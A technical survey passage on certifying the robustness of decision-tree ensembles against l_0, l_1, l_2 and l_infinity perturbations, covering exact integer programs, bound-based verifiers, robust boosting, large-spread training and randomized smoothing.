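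Chen and colleagues tested the method under l_infinity on boosted ensembles of 4 to 1,000 trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They used a ten-step binary search to find the largest radius the method could certify. For ordinarily trained models, this radius averaged between 66% and 100% of the exact one. Merging saved the most time on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, with 300 trees of depth eight. It took 1.29 seconds per input, compared with 68 minutes for the exact method, and certified a radius 79% as large.

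A somewhat better bound uses overlaps between neighbouring groups as well as within them. It is the lowest total along any chain of leaves in which each leaf overlaps the next. On HIGGS, this raised the average certified radius only from 0.0022 to 0.0023 and increased the time to 22 seconds.

### The extra distance check for l_p

Wang and colleagues adapt the method to l_p using the point-to-box distance that works for single trees. They first discard every leaf whose l_p distance from the input exceeds ε. Then, for each clique, they intersect the boxes, compute the l_p distance from the input to the intersection, and discard the clique if that distance exceeds ε. The second check takes O(d) time per clique and removes the false combinations that the pairwise test fails to remove.

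In the three-tree example, this check makes the l_1 and l_2 problems easier than the l_infinity one:

| Trees merged | Bound under l_infinity | Bound under l_1 or l_2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1 and 2 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| all three | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Merging trees 1 and 2 under l_1 or l_2 shows that the attacker can't reach both of their low leaves at once. The lowest total for the pair is then 1 instead of −2, so the verifier can certify the input without merging tree 3.

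The check enforces the shared budget only within a group. When the verifier adds up the lowest values of several groups, it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget in each one. The knapsack table for stumps can't fix this by dividing the budget among the groups, because moving one feature may change the outputs of trees in several groups. A table that counted the move once per group would overstate the total perturbation, and the verifier could issue a false certificate. Calzavara and colleagues avoid the problem by training large-spread ensembles, in which attacks on different trees don't interfere.

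Wang and colleagues tested their l_1 version on five ensembles of 20 trees trained to be robust under l_infinity. They merged groups of three over two levels, which left three groups of up to nine trees, and the attacker could spend the full budget once in each. Even so, the verified error equaled the exact error on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, MNIST 2 vs. 6 with ε = 0.3, the verified error was 8.80% and the exact error was 8.60%, and their method took 0.012 seconds per image compared with 0.098 for the exact method. The image results are all multiples of 0.2%, which would fit a sample of 500 images, and in that case the two methods' results differed on one image.

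These ensembles are small, and the exact method took less than a tenth of a second on all of them. The comparison also leaves out the bound for the l_infinity box, so it doesn't show how many certificates needed the distance check. With several hundred trees in dozens of groups, the attacker could use the budget dozens of times, and the bound might be much looser.

### An exact encoding as an integer program

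Kantchelian and colleagues published the exact method used in these comparisons alongside their hardness proof. The method translates the search for the nearest attack into a mixed-integer linear program, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables limited to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs can take exponential time but are often fast in practice.

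The root of the two-feature tree from the clipping example tests whether feature 1 exceeds 0.6. The tree outputs −1 when feature 2 exceeds 0.9 on the left branch or 0.5 on the right branch, and +1 otherwise. The input is again (0, 0), with correct label +1.

The program has one threshold variable, either 0 or 1, for each test:

- a = 1 if feature 1 is at most 0.6
- b = 1 if feature 2 is at most 0.5
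- c = 1 if feature 2 is at most 0.9

A value that is at most 0.5 is also at most 0.9, so the program needs the constraint b ≤ c. There is also one leaf variable for each leaf, from z_1 to z_4 in left-to-right order, and z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 = 1. Three more constraints tie the leaves to the tests:

- z_1 + z_2 = a = 1 − (z_3 + z_4)
- z_1 ≤ c ≤ 1 − z_2
- z_3 ≤ b ≤ 1 − z_4

Once the threshold variables are fixed, these constraints set one leaf variable to 1 and the others to 0. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore declare the leaf variables as continuous, so the solver only has to branch on the thresholds. The last constraint, z_1 − z_2 + z_3 − z_4 ≤ 0, requires an attack. Its coefficients are the leaf values.

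For an ensemble, each tree gets its own leaf variables, and the attack constraint sums the values of all the trees. Trees that test the same threshold share one variable, and constraints like b ≤ c link different thresholds on the same feature, so a single input must produce all the leaves. The program grows only linearly with the size of the model.

The norm appears in the objective that the solver minimises. Once the threshold variables fix the interval that a feature lies in, the smallest change that moves the feature into that interval is known, and so is its p-th power. The objective is therefore linear in the threshold variables for any finite p.

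| Norm | Quantity to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| l_0 | (1 − a) + (1 − b) | 1 |
| l_1 | 0.6(1 − a) + 0.5(1 − b) + 0.4(1 − c) | 0.9 |
| l_2, squared | 0.36(1 − a) + 0.25(1 − b) + 0.56(1 − c) | 0.61 |
| l_infinity | s, where 0.6(1 − a) ≤ s and 0.5(1 − b) + 0.4(1 − c) ≤ s | 0.6 |

The l_infinity norm is a maximum rather than a sum, so it needs one extra variable, s, and one extra constraint per feature. The finite norms are therefore simpler to write down here, the reverse of the situation for stumps. If the user only wants to know whether an attack exists within a given ε, l_infinity is simpler, because the verifier can delete every leaf outside the box. For l_p, the verifier has to keep the whole sum below ε^p, which is a knapsack constraint.

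Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact distances under l_0, l_1, l_2 and l_infinity for 100 MNIST images and an ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth four. Wang and colleagues were therefore wrong to write, four years later, that all previous work on verifying tree ensembles considered only l_infinity.

The encoding can also include other linear constraints on the features. If K columns one-hot encode a categorical feature, a single equation on their threshold variables ensures that exactly one column is 1. Under l_0, changes to different features can be weighted differently.

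"Exact" here means exact up to the solver's numerical tolerance. Where an interval doesn't include its nearest end, the attacker has to move slightly past the threshold, and Kantchelian and colleagues represent this extra step by 0.0001. Their printed formula subtracts the step, although a real attack would have to add it. This makes the distance slightly too small, which is safe for a certificate. Code that adds the step instead can overstate the robust radius. On the Webspam dataset, Chen and colleagues found an average exact radius of 0.00076, so an error of 0.0001 would be 13% of it.

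Letting the threshold variables take fractional values turns the program into a linear one and gives a sound lower bound on the distance. Chen and colleagues found that this method was still slow and its bound loose. On HIGGS, it took 50 minutes per input, and the average certified radius was 0.00035, an eighth of the exact 0.0028.

### How large an ensemble current verifiers can handle

The number of trees alone is a poor guide to the exact method's running time. Kantchelian and colleagues retrained their MNIST model on attacked images, which gave 1,000 trees of depth six, and the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine. Chen and colleagues later ran the same encoding on another robustly trained ensemble of the same size and depth, for the same two digits, and the solver took 91.5 seconds per image. Differences in training method, solver and machine may all have contributed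 to the gap.

For the retrained model, Kantchelian and colleagues reported the best attack the solver found within an hour, which gives only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest attack. Their finding that retraining against l_0 attacks weakened the model under the other three norms is therefore secure. The improvement they report under l_0 is less certain, because the solver may have missed closer attacks.

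*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2021) introduced Veritas, a verifier that searches the same cliques in a different order. It picks a leaf in the first tree, then an overlapping leaf in the second, and so on, always extending the most promising partial choice. It ranks each partial choice by adding the values of the chosen leaves to the worst value that each remaining tree could still contribute. The worst total on its list is always a sound bound, so the user can stop the search at any time. A second ranking rule is faster at finding complete choices, which are real attacks.

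On seven datasets, the average radius that Veritas certified under l_infinity was 85.5% to 99.5% of the exact average, compared with 46.3% to 91.7% for the merging method on the same models. Veritas never used more than 150 MiB of memory. The merging method's time and memory use were harder to control. On ten inputs from a forestry dataset, it took 0.43 seconds on average with two levels and 11 seconds with three, and it ran out of its 8 GiB of memory with four.

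Veritas was 1,828 times as fast as the exact method on HIGGS but slower on MNIST 2 vs. 6. The exact method needed only 0.66 seconds there for 1,000 trees of depth four, and Devos and colleagues could not explain why. They also found that stopping the exact solver early saves little time, because its bounds stay loose until just before it finishes. Accepting a 20% gap between its upper and lower bounds would have saved 12 minutes out of 114 hours.

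Tests on problems harder than robustness verification give some idea of the limits. In an earlier version of the paper, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020) used Veritas to bound the highest output of an ensemble under random constraints on the features, for models with 25 to 500 trees and depths from three to eight. Within 30 seconds, the gap between the upper and lower bounds was at most 50% in over 95% of cases on three datasets, and in 69% on HIGGS. Robustness is easier to verify because a small ball around one input usually rules out most of the leaves.

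The published robustness tests of Veritas use l_infinity, but its design doesn't require the perturbation region to be a box. It accepts any constraint that can reject a partial choice of leaves, as long as every extension of a rejected choice is also rejected. An l_p limit meets this condition because adding a leaf never enlarges the intersection of the leaves' boxes, so the intersection never gets closer to the input. The verifier can drop a partial choice once the intersection's l_p distance from the input exceeds ε. Unlike merging, this search would apply a single limit to the perturbation needed to reach all the leaves chosen so far.

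Devos, Cascioli and Davis (2024), in *Robustness Verification of Multi-Class Tree Ensembles*, extended Veritas to models with many labels, again with box constraints. Their largest boosted model had 520 trees of depth five, 20 for each of 26 letters, and verification took 0.15 seconds per problem on average. They report that the usual method, comparing labels two at a time, left 7% to 30% of problems unsettled on every dataset except a simple synthetic one. These problems involve an attacker who wants one particular wrong label, which must score higher than all the others at the same input. An ordinary certificate only has to show that no wrong label scores higher than the correct one, so comparing the correct label with each wrong label in turn is still exact.

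More recent work has mostly kept to l_infinity or studied other properties. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) ran the 2016 encoding under l_infinity with the open-source solver SCIP. They tested random forests, which average independently trained trees, with 5 to 125 trees and depths from three to nine. Verification time grew exponentially, or as a high-degree polynomial, with both the depth and the number of trees. Boosted ensembles were about ten times as fast to verify as most forests, but they tuned each model's size separately, so size may explain part of the difference.

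In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a similar integer program to search the whole input space for places where a small rise in one feature changes the output sharply and a further rise changes it back. They solved most cases within about an hour and a half, on models with up to 1,000 trees of depth eight. Only one feature moves, so every l_p norm with p above zero measures the change identically. The results therefore give little evidence of how the same solver would perform with a budget shared among hundreds of features.

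*Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) also uses the boxes on which an ensemble's output is constant, but to measure fairness and global robustness rather than to certify single inputs. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) checks boosted models of earthquake ground movement against rules from geotechnical engineering. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. Each query on a single boosted ensemble took under a second. In 0.19 seconds, the solver found a violation of one rule that a grid search with 1.6 billion evaluations had missed.

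The largest tests of norm-ball verifiers therefore differ greatly from norm to norm. The times below are averages per input, and all the HIGGS times come from the tests by Devos and colleagues.

| Method | Answer | Norms in the test | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| integer program | exact | l_0, l_1, l_2, l_infinity | 1,000 trees, depth 4 (MNIST) | not reported |
| integer program | exact | l_infinity | 300 trees, depth 8 (HIGGS) | 2,640 s |
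| merging | lower bound | l_infinity | 300 trees, depth 8 (HIGGS) | 2.87 s |
| Veritas | lower bound and attacks | l_infinity | 300 trees, depth 8 (HIGGS) | 1.45 s |
| merging with distance check | lower bound | l_1 | 20 trees (MNIST) | 0.012 s |

Someone who needs an l_1 or l_2 certificate for several hundred deep trees can first run Veritas on the l_infinity box with the same ε. If Veritas doesn't certify the box, the integer program can use the l_1 or l_2 norm itself. Even if the solver runs out of time, its lower bound on the distance to the nearest attack may be above ε, which is enough for a certificate.

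## Training tree ensembles that can be certified under an l_p budget

Two kinds of training can make a tree ensemble easier to certify. Robust training makes more inputs safe from attack, while verifiable training gives the model a structure that lets a verifier decide quickly whether an input is safe. An ensemble can have either property without the other. For example, exact verification of the breast-cancer stumps against one-feature changes took 0.0006 seconds per input, but the verified error was 95.62%.

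### Putting the verifier inside the loss

Wang and colleagues train robust models by boosting, which adds one stump at a time and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Each new stump has four parameters: the feature j it tests, the threshold b, the value w_l below the threshold, and the amount w_r that it adds at or above the threshold. Ordinary boosting chooses them to minimise the sum of exp(−yF(x)) over the training examples. Robust boosting replaces each example with the worst input in its ball:

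minimise Σ over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of exp(−yF(x + δ)) ]

This loss falls as the margin rises, so the worst loss is exp(−G), where G is the worst margin. Computing G exactly would require solving a knapsack problem for every example and every candidate stump, so Wang and colleagues use the lower bound from their grid table. This lower bound on the margin gives an upper bound on the worst loss, and training minimises that upper bound.

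For a candidate feature and threshold, the attacker can leave the example on either side of the threshold. Let A be the lowest margin that the earlier stumps can have if feature j ends up below b, and B the lowest if it ends up at or above b. With the new stump, the worst margin is

min( A + y·w_l , B + y·(w_l + w_r) ).

To find A and B, the trainer fills in the budget table for the other features and adds feature j last. For each amount of budget the attacker could use on feature j, it combines the lowest score from that feature with the lowest score the other features can reach on the remaining budget. A and B don't depend on the new leaf values, so the trainer computes them once and then adjusts w_l and w_r.

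Suppose ε is 1 and the trainer considers adding a stump to the four-threshold example, on a fifth feature with its threshold at 0.5. Under l_1, where all features share the budget, an attacker who leaves the fifth feature alone can bring the old score down to 0.5. An attacker who crosses the new threshold has 0.5 of the budget left, which is enough for B or C, so the old score falls only to 5.5. The worst margin with the new stump is w_l + min(0.5, 5.5 + w_r). The trainer can lower w_r as far as −5, perhaps to correct examples of the other class, without making this example less robust. Under l_infinity, the old score can fall to −9.5 on either side of the new threshold, so any negative w_r lowers the worst margin.

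For each example, the loss is the larger of two exponentials, exp(−A − y·w_l) and exp(−B − y·(w_l + w_r)). Both are convex in w_l and w_r together, the larger of two convex functions is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The whole objective is therefore convex, and no poor local minimum can trap the trainer. (The proof in the paper's appendix calls the exponential loss increasing. It is decreasing, and the argument needs it to be.)

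The trainer alternates between the two leaf parameters. With w_r fixed, each example has a weight γ equal to the larger of exp(−A) and exp(−B − y·w_r), and the best w_l has a closed form:

w_l = ½ ln( total γ of the positive examples / total γ of the negative examples )

With w_l fixed, the trainer finds w_r by bisection, and it alternates between updating the two. A point that neither update can improve is the true minimum, because the position of every kink in the loss depends only on w_r. With some other convex functions, alternating updates can get stuck at a kink. The trainer repeats the procedure for every candidate feature and threshold and keeps the stump with the lowest loss.

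For each training example, an ensemble of T stumps needs at most T + 1 versions of the table: one for each feature in use, which leaves that feature out, and one shared by all the features that no stump has tested yet. Wang and colleagues state that adding a stump takes O(TN(Pd + T) + dBT) time, where N is the number of examples, P the number of grid steps and B the number of candidate thresholds per feature. The second term should also be multiplied by N, because every candidate split needs a bound for every example.

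### Starting with a small budget

Wang and colleagues found that training works better if the budget ε starts small and grows. An extreme case shows why. Suppose the features are pixels with values between 0 and 1, and the trainer uses an l_1 budget of 1 from the beginning. The attacker can move any one pixel across any threshold, so every image can reach both leaves of the first stump. The worst-case loss is lowest when the two leaves have the same value, but then the stump gives every image the same output. The same thing happens with the second stump, so boosting makes no progress.

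With a budget of 0.25, a black pixel cannot cross a threshold at 0.5, so the first stumps can separate the classes. Once there are many stumps on different pixels, an attacker with a budget of 1 can cross only two thresholds that are 0.5 away, and the remaining stumps can outvote those two. The trainer can then use the full budget. This works because the pixels share the budget. Under l_infinity with ε = 1, the attacker can set every pixel to any value, so adding stumps never helps.

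Wang and colleagues raise ε as they add stumps to a stump ensemble, and with depth when they train trees. They chose the schedule length by trying values near the ratio of the l_p radius to the l_infinity radius used for comparison. For an l_1 radius of 1 and an l_infinity radius of 0.3, the best lengths were 2, 3 and 4.

### Using up the budget inside a tree

For a deeper tree, the trainer keeps track of how much budget each example needs to reach each node. If the path to a node goes the opposite way from the example at some tests, the attacker has to move those features to their thresholds. The remaining budget at the node is

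ε(x) = ( ε^p − Σ |x_j − b|^p )^(1/p),

where the sum runs over those tests.

Suppose an example is at (0, 0) and the root tests whether feature 1 exceeds 0.6. With ε = 1, an attacker who moves the example into the right child can still change feature 2 by up to 0.4 under l_1, 0.8 under l_2 and 1 under l_infinity. The attacker can therefore cross a threshold at 0.5 on feature 2 under l_2 and l_infinity, but not under l_1. In the left child, where the unperturbed example falls, the attacker still has the whole budget. Wang and colleagues use each feature only once on any path because the formula would count two tests of the same feature as two separate moves.

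For boosted trees, the trainer also needs a bound on what the earlier trees can contribute. Wang and colleagues compute the worst output of each earlier tree separately and add these up, which they call a relatively loose bound. This sum lets the attacker use the same budget again in every tree, so the trainer accounts for the shared budget within the new tree but not between trees.

Their formula also gives the earlier trees only the budget that remains at the current node, which can miss attacks. In the example, the attacker has already moved feature 1 by 0.6, and that move may have changed the output of an earlier tree that tests feature 1. Giving the earlier trees the full ε would be safe. The flaw affects the training objective but not the l_1 errors that Wang and colleagues report for stumps, because they measured those separately with the exact integer program.

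### How much l_1 training helps

Wang and colleagues compared ordinary boosting, Andriushchenko and Hein's l_infinity training, and their own l_1 training. For the larger l_1 budgets, they chose radii such that neither the l_1 ball nor the l_infinity box contains the other. They trained the l_infinity models with ε = 0.2 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.3 for the other datasets. The breast-cancer models have 20 stumps and the others have 40.

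| Dataset | l_1 budget | l_1 verified error, standard training | l_1 verified error, l_infinity training | l_1 verified error, l_1 training | Ordinary error, standard training | Ordinary error, l_infinity training | Ordinary error, l_1 training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 95.62% | 99.27% | 35.77% | 0.73% | 4.37% | 1.46% |
| Fashion-MNIST shoes | 0.5 | 87.5% | 57.05% | 32.20% | 5.05% | 9.25% | 12.40% |
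| MNIST 1 vs. 5 | 1.0 | 66.01% | 17.46% | 16.23% | 0.59% | 1.33% | 4.49% |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | 1.0 | 99.49% | 44.22% | 33.46% | 2.81% | 3.91% | 7.73% |

On MNIST 2 vs. 6, l_1 training reduced the verified error from 99.49% to 33.46% against an attacker with enough budget to turn one black pixel white, but it raised the ordinary error from 2.81% to 7.73%. Training for l_infinity robustness achieved much of the same improvement, with a verified error of 44.22% and an ordinary error of 3.91%.

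How much l_1 training helps varies a lot between datasets. On breast cancer, l_infinity training did not help against the l_1 attacker, while l_1 training reduced the verified error by more than 60 percentage points. On MNIST 1 vs. 5, l_1 training improved on l_infinity training by only 1.2 points and added 3.2 points of ordinary error, a trade-off few users would accept.

The gains are small when the radii are equal. On MNIST 2 vs. 6 with ε = 0.3, l_1 training reduced the verified error from 9.64% to 8.24% and the ordinary error from 4.52% to 3.71%. The l_infinity box contains the l_1 ball of the same radius, so l_infinity training already protects against the l_1 attacker, but it also guards against attacks that this attacker can't make.

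Models trained for a large l_1 budget are usually weaker against an l_infinity attacker. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the model trained for an l_1 budget of 1 had an l_infinity verified error of 15.28% at ε = 0.3, compared with 8.69% for the model trained for l_infinity. Whoever trains the model therefore has to know which attacker to expect.

Results for l_2 were mixed. With a budget of 0.8, switching from l_infinity to l_2 training reduced the verified error on MNIST 1 vs. 5 from 66.45% to 36.56%. On MNIST 2 vs. 6, the verified error fell only from 85.52% to 76.98%, and the ordinary error rose from 3.91% to 13.67%. The standard-training figures in this comparison are unreliable. Three of the four are identical to the l_infinity errors the paper gives for smaller models, which suggests a copying mistake.

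Deeper trees did worse than stumps. On Fashion-MNIST shoes with an l_1 budget of 0.5, five l_1-trained trees of depth five had a verified error of 65.18% and an ordinary error of 18.71%, compared with 32.20% and 12.40% for 40 stumps. The loose bound on earlier trees may partly explain this, but the ensembles of deeper trees were also much smaller and trained on a subsample of 5,000 images.

### Keeping attacks on different trees apart

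Verifiable training addresses the problem that a verifier of an ordinary ensemble can't work out the best attack on each tree and combine the results, because the attacks may conflict. In an example from Calzavara and colleagues' 2023 paper, feature 1 has the value 11, and the attacker can change it by at most 2. One tree makes a mistake if the feature falls to 10 or below, and another does if it rises above 12, so the attacker can defeat either tree but not both.

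One solution is to train a large-spread ensemble, in which thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. An attacker can only push a feature across thresholds within ε of its current value. These thresholds lie in an interval of length 2ε, so they all belong to the same tree, and no feature can be used to attack two trees. Thresholds within a single tree can be any distance apart.

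Attacks on different trees therefore change different features, and the attacker can combine them without conflict. For finite p, the attacks still share one budget, because the p-th power of the combined perturbation's norm is the sum of the p-th powers of the separate norms. Under l_infinity, the combined norm is the largest of the separate norms.

The condition excludes the ensembles that encode 3-SAT, because those test the same feature at 0.5 in many trees. It becomes more restrictive as ε grows. If features run from 0 to 1, at most four trees can test the same feature when ε is 0.15, and at most two when ε is 0.3. No two trees can share a feature once ε reaches 0.5.

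Under l_0, two trees can never share a feature, whatever the attacker's limit. The definition measures the gap between two thresholds in the attacker's norm, and the l_0 size of a gap is at most 1, which is never more than twice the limit. This makes sense because an l_0 attacker can move a feature any distance and cross widely separated thresholds at once.

### Majority votes need only sorting

If the ensemble counts votes, defeating any tree is worth exactly one vote. The attacker has no reason to choose an expensive tree over a cheap one, so the knapsack problem disappears. Calzavara and colleagues verify such an ensemble in three steps:

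1. In each tree, find the smallest perturbation that reaches a leaf with the wrong label.
2. Sort the trees by the size of that perturbation.
3. Combine the cheapest (m + 1)/2 attacks, where m is the number of trees, and certify the input if their total norm exceeds ε.

The number of trees, m, is odd, so there are no ties. If fewer than (m + 1)/2 trees have a wrong leaf within reach, the verifier certifies the input immediately. The procedure takes O(N + m log m) time, where N is the number of nodes in the ensemble.

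Suppose an ensemble has five stumps on different features, and the attacker can flip them with changes of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The attacker needs three votes, so the smallest attack flips the first three stumps. Its size is 0.9 under l_1, 0.54 under l_2, 0.4 under l_infinity and 3 under l_0. Finding it takes the same amount of computation under each norm.

This only works if the deployed model counts votes. Some libraries combine trees in other ways, such as averaging their leaf probabilities. Trees then contribute different amounts, and a proof for the voting version doesn't apply.

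### Boosted trees bring back the knapsack problem

Boosted trees add up numerical outputs, so some attacks lower the margin more than others. A large-spread ensemble is still easy to verify under l_infinity. Calzavara and colleagues find the reachable leaf in each tree that lowers the margin the most, then add up the losses. The attacker can reach all these leaves at once because combining the attacks doesn't increase the largest change to any single feature. The computation takes time linear in the number of nodes.

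When p is finite, every reachable leaf is an item in a knapsack problem. Its weight is the p-th power of its distance from the input, and its value is the amount by which it lowers the margin. The attacker can choose at most one leaf per tree. The verifier solves this with a budget table, as for stumps, but adds one tree at a time instead of one feature.

| Norm | Majority vote | Boosted |
|---|---|---|
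| l_infinity | polynomial | linear |
| l_0 | polynomial | polynomial |
| l_p, whole p ≥ 1 | polynomial | NP-hard, with a pseudo-polynomial table |

The l_0 entry for boosted trees contradicts the 2024 preprint's theorem that verification is NP-hard for p = 0 and every positive integer p. Calzavara and colleagues kept the statement in the version published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025.

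The statement is correct for every finite p above zero. An ensemble with one stump per feature is large-spread because no feature occurs in two trees. The reduction from knapsack builds this kind of ensemble, so it also proves hardness for large-spread ensembles, despite the error in the published extension to larger p.

For p = 0, the statement is false unless P = NP, because the budget table needs at most d + 1 columns. With 101 trees of 64 leaves each and 254 features, filling the table takes about 1.6 million steps.

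In the preprint, Calzavara and colleagues argue that their l_0 reduction takes polynomial time because only one leaf per tree matters. But the reduction must still produce every test on the path to that leaf, which means a billion tests for the ten-digit number 1,000,000,000.

### Training a large-spread ensemble

Calzavara and colleagues first tried selecting suitable trees from an ordinary random forest. This failed because the trees reused the same important features, often with the same thresholds, so any two of them violated the large-spread condition. They also proved that finding a large-spread subset of a given size is NP-hard.

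Their 2023 method therefore changes the trees as well. It trains several times as many trees as it needs and starts the ensemble with a random one. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the ensemble on the fewest features. Where two thresholds are too close, it pushes them apart by a random amount and checks again, since the move may create new conflicts. If conflicts remain after a fixed number of rounds, it discards the tree. For larger ensembles, it can also divide the features into groups and train some of the trees on each group, because trees from different groups can't conflict.

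Training usually took less than three minutes. The slowest run, on Webspam with 101 trees of depth six and the largest budget, took 1,835 seconds (about 31 minutes).

Calzavara and colleagues use a simpler method for boosted trees. They modified the LightGBM boosting library to record every threshold it uses. A new tree cannot split a feature at a threshold within 2ε of one that an earlier tree used for that feature, though thresholds within the same tree can be closer. The available splits gradually run out, which can stop training early.

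Boosting loses much less accuracy than majority voting. With majority votes, 101 trees and the largest budgets, the 2023 method reduced accuracy from 0.98 to 0.88 on REWEMA, a malware dataset, and from 0.94 to 0.85 on Webspam. Boosting reduced accuracy by at most 0.03. Each boosted tree learns under the restriction and can correct the errors of earlier trees, whereas the 2023 method moves thresholds after the trees have learned. On Webspam with an l_infinity budget of 0.0006, Calzavara and colleagues found an accuracy of 0.97 for boosting and 0.85 for voting. The shares of inputs that were both correct and robust were 0.96 for boosting and 0.82 for voting.

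The model with a polynomial-time verification guarantee for every norm is often less accurate than a boosted ensemble. A user who needs an l_1 or l_2 certificate may still prefer boosting, because the knapsack table is fast to compute in practice.

### What the experiments found

The next table compares ordinary boosted ensembles with large-spread ones at the largest budget that Calzavara and colleagues tested for each norm. Robustness is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout the ball. Some entries are ranges because the verifiers for ordinary ensembles stopped after 10 seconds per input and left some inputs undecided.

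| Dataset | Norm and budget | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robustness, ordinary | Robustness, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | l_infinity, 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.47 to 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_0, 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_1, 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_infinity, 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
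| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.23 to 0.65 | 0.96 |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_1, 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.80 to 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Webspam | l_infinity, 0.0008 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.61 to 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Webspam | l_0, 3 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.79 |
| Webspam | l_1, 0.004 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not available | 0.89 |

Accuracy fell by 0.03 only on Webspam, under l_0 and l_1. For l_0, the trees could not share any of the dataset's 254 features, so some loss is unsurprising. Robustness figures for the ordinary Webspam models are missing because the integer program could not handle them. Under l_0, it ran out of time on more than 90% of inputs.

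Large-spread training doesn't reliably make a model more robust. Robustness against three changed features rose sharply on MNIST, but robustness under an l_1 budget of 0.15 fell from 0.72 to 0.66 on Fashion-MNIST. Calzavara and colleagues attribute such drops to the large-spread models being much smaller than the ordinary ones. They chose each model's settings for accuracy alone, so selecting for robustness as well might give better results.

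Verification times were much more consistent. Using 500 inputs, Calzavara and colleagues compared their verifier on large-spread models with existing verifiers on ordinary models with the same number of trees and nodes. The existing verifiers were the integer program for l_0 and l_1, and SILVA, which tracks boxes of inputs through the trees, for l_infinity.

| Dataset | Norm and budget | Existing verifier, ordinary model | New verifier, large-spread model |
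|---|---|---|---|
| Webspam | l_0, 1 to 3 | 902 s | 2 s |
| Webspam | l_infinity, 0.0008 | 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_infinity, 0.015 | 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | l_0, 1 to 3 | 23 s | 1 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_1, 0.15 | 46 s | 4 s |
| MNIST 2 vs. 6 | l_infinity, 0.01 | 1 s | 13 s |

The last row is an exception that Calzavara and colleagues could not explain. In a separate test on Fashion-MNIST, the speedup exceeded 400 times for ensembles of 125 trees, even though a 30-second limit per input capped the slower verifiers' times. Each verifier ran on its own kind of model, so these tests can't separate the effect of the new algorithm from that of easier models.

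In the 2023 tests on the MNIST test set, with a limit of one minute per image, SILVA took 14,448 seconds and up to 64 GB of memory on an ordinary model with 101 trees of depth six, and left 190 images undecided. Raising the limit to ten minutes still left 166 undecided. The new verifier decided every image for the large-spread model in a total of 129 seconds, using 0.03 GB.

All these budgets are small. The largest l_1 budget on MNIST was 0.15, compared with 1 in the robust-training experiments. At a budget of 1 on pixels between 0 and 1, no two trees could share a feature, and these experiments don't show how accurate the models would be under l_1.

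Calzavara and colleagues also tested large-spread models on Twitter spam accounts and spam links. They checked three properties:

- Changing any one cheaply manipulated feature has a limited effect on the score.
- Changing all such features together can lower the score by only a limited amount.
- Small changes to every feature, measured in standard deviations, have a limited effect on the score.

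The models satisfied all three properties on every test input and lost at most 0.02 in accuracy. Verifying one property over a whole test set took at most 12 seconds. None of these properties makes several features share a distance budget, so we can infer little about l_1 or l_2 from the results. Calzavara and colleagues also had no verifier that could check the same properties directly on ordinary models, so those models might have satisfied them too.

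Ahmad (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, proves that the related problem of checking the sensitivity of an ordinary ensemble's output is NP-hard. Ahmad's method translates the problem into linear constraints on 0-1 variables and lets the user trade precision for speed.

### Combining robust and verifiable training

Stump ensembles can have both properties without any extra condition. Because a verifier can group stumps by feature, it can use the grid table to certify the l_1-trained stumps of Wang and colleagues, however close their thresholds are. This makes them more practical than large-spread trees at large l_1 budgets on image data, if their ordinary error is acceptable.

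For deeper trees, Calzavara and colleagues suggest adding existing robust training to their method, but they don't test the combination. The weakest step in robust training of boosted trees is adding up the earlier trees' separate worst outputs, and the large-spread condition would strengthen it. In an ordinary ensemble, the attacker may not be able to cause all those outputs at once, because they may require conflicting changes to the same feature. In a large-spread ensemble under l_infinity, the attacker can, so the sum is the exact worst score. Under l_1 or l_2, the sum would still let the attacker use the whole budget in every tree, but the trainer could replace it with the knapsack table over leaves, which divides the budget among the trees.

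## Certifying a smoothed stump ensemble with independent noise

Every verifier discussed so far certifies the ensemble itself, so under l_1 or l_2 it must compute how an attacker would divide one budget among many features. Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, which adds random noise to the input before running the ensemble. For stumps, l_1 and l_2 certificates for this smoothed classifier are quick to compute. But when the input has many features, these certificates guarantee very little under l_infinity.

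### From noisy copies to a radius

Randomized smoothing can start from any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds noise to the input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets this label. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so p can't change much, whatever the base classifier is. If p is above 1/2, the label therefore stays the same within some radius R, which depends on p and the noise.

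| Noise on each feature | Norm | Certified radius | Example with p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| uniform between −λ and λ | l_1 | R = 2λ(p − 1/2) | λ = 1 gives 0.8 |
| normal with standard deviation σ | l_2 | R = σΦ⁻¹(p) | σ = 0.5 gives 0.64 |

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28.

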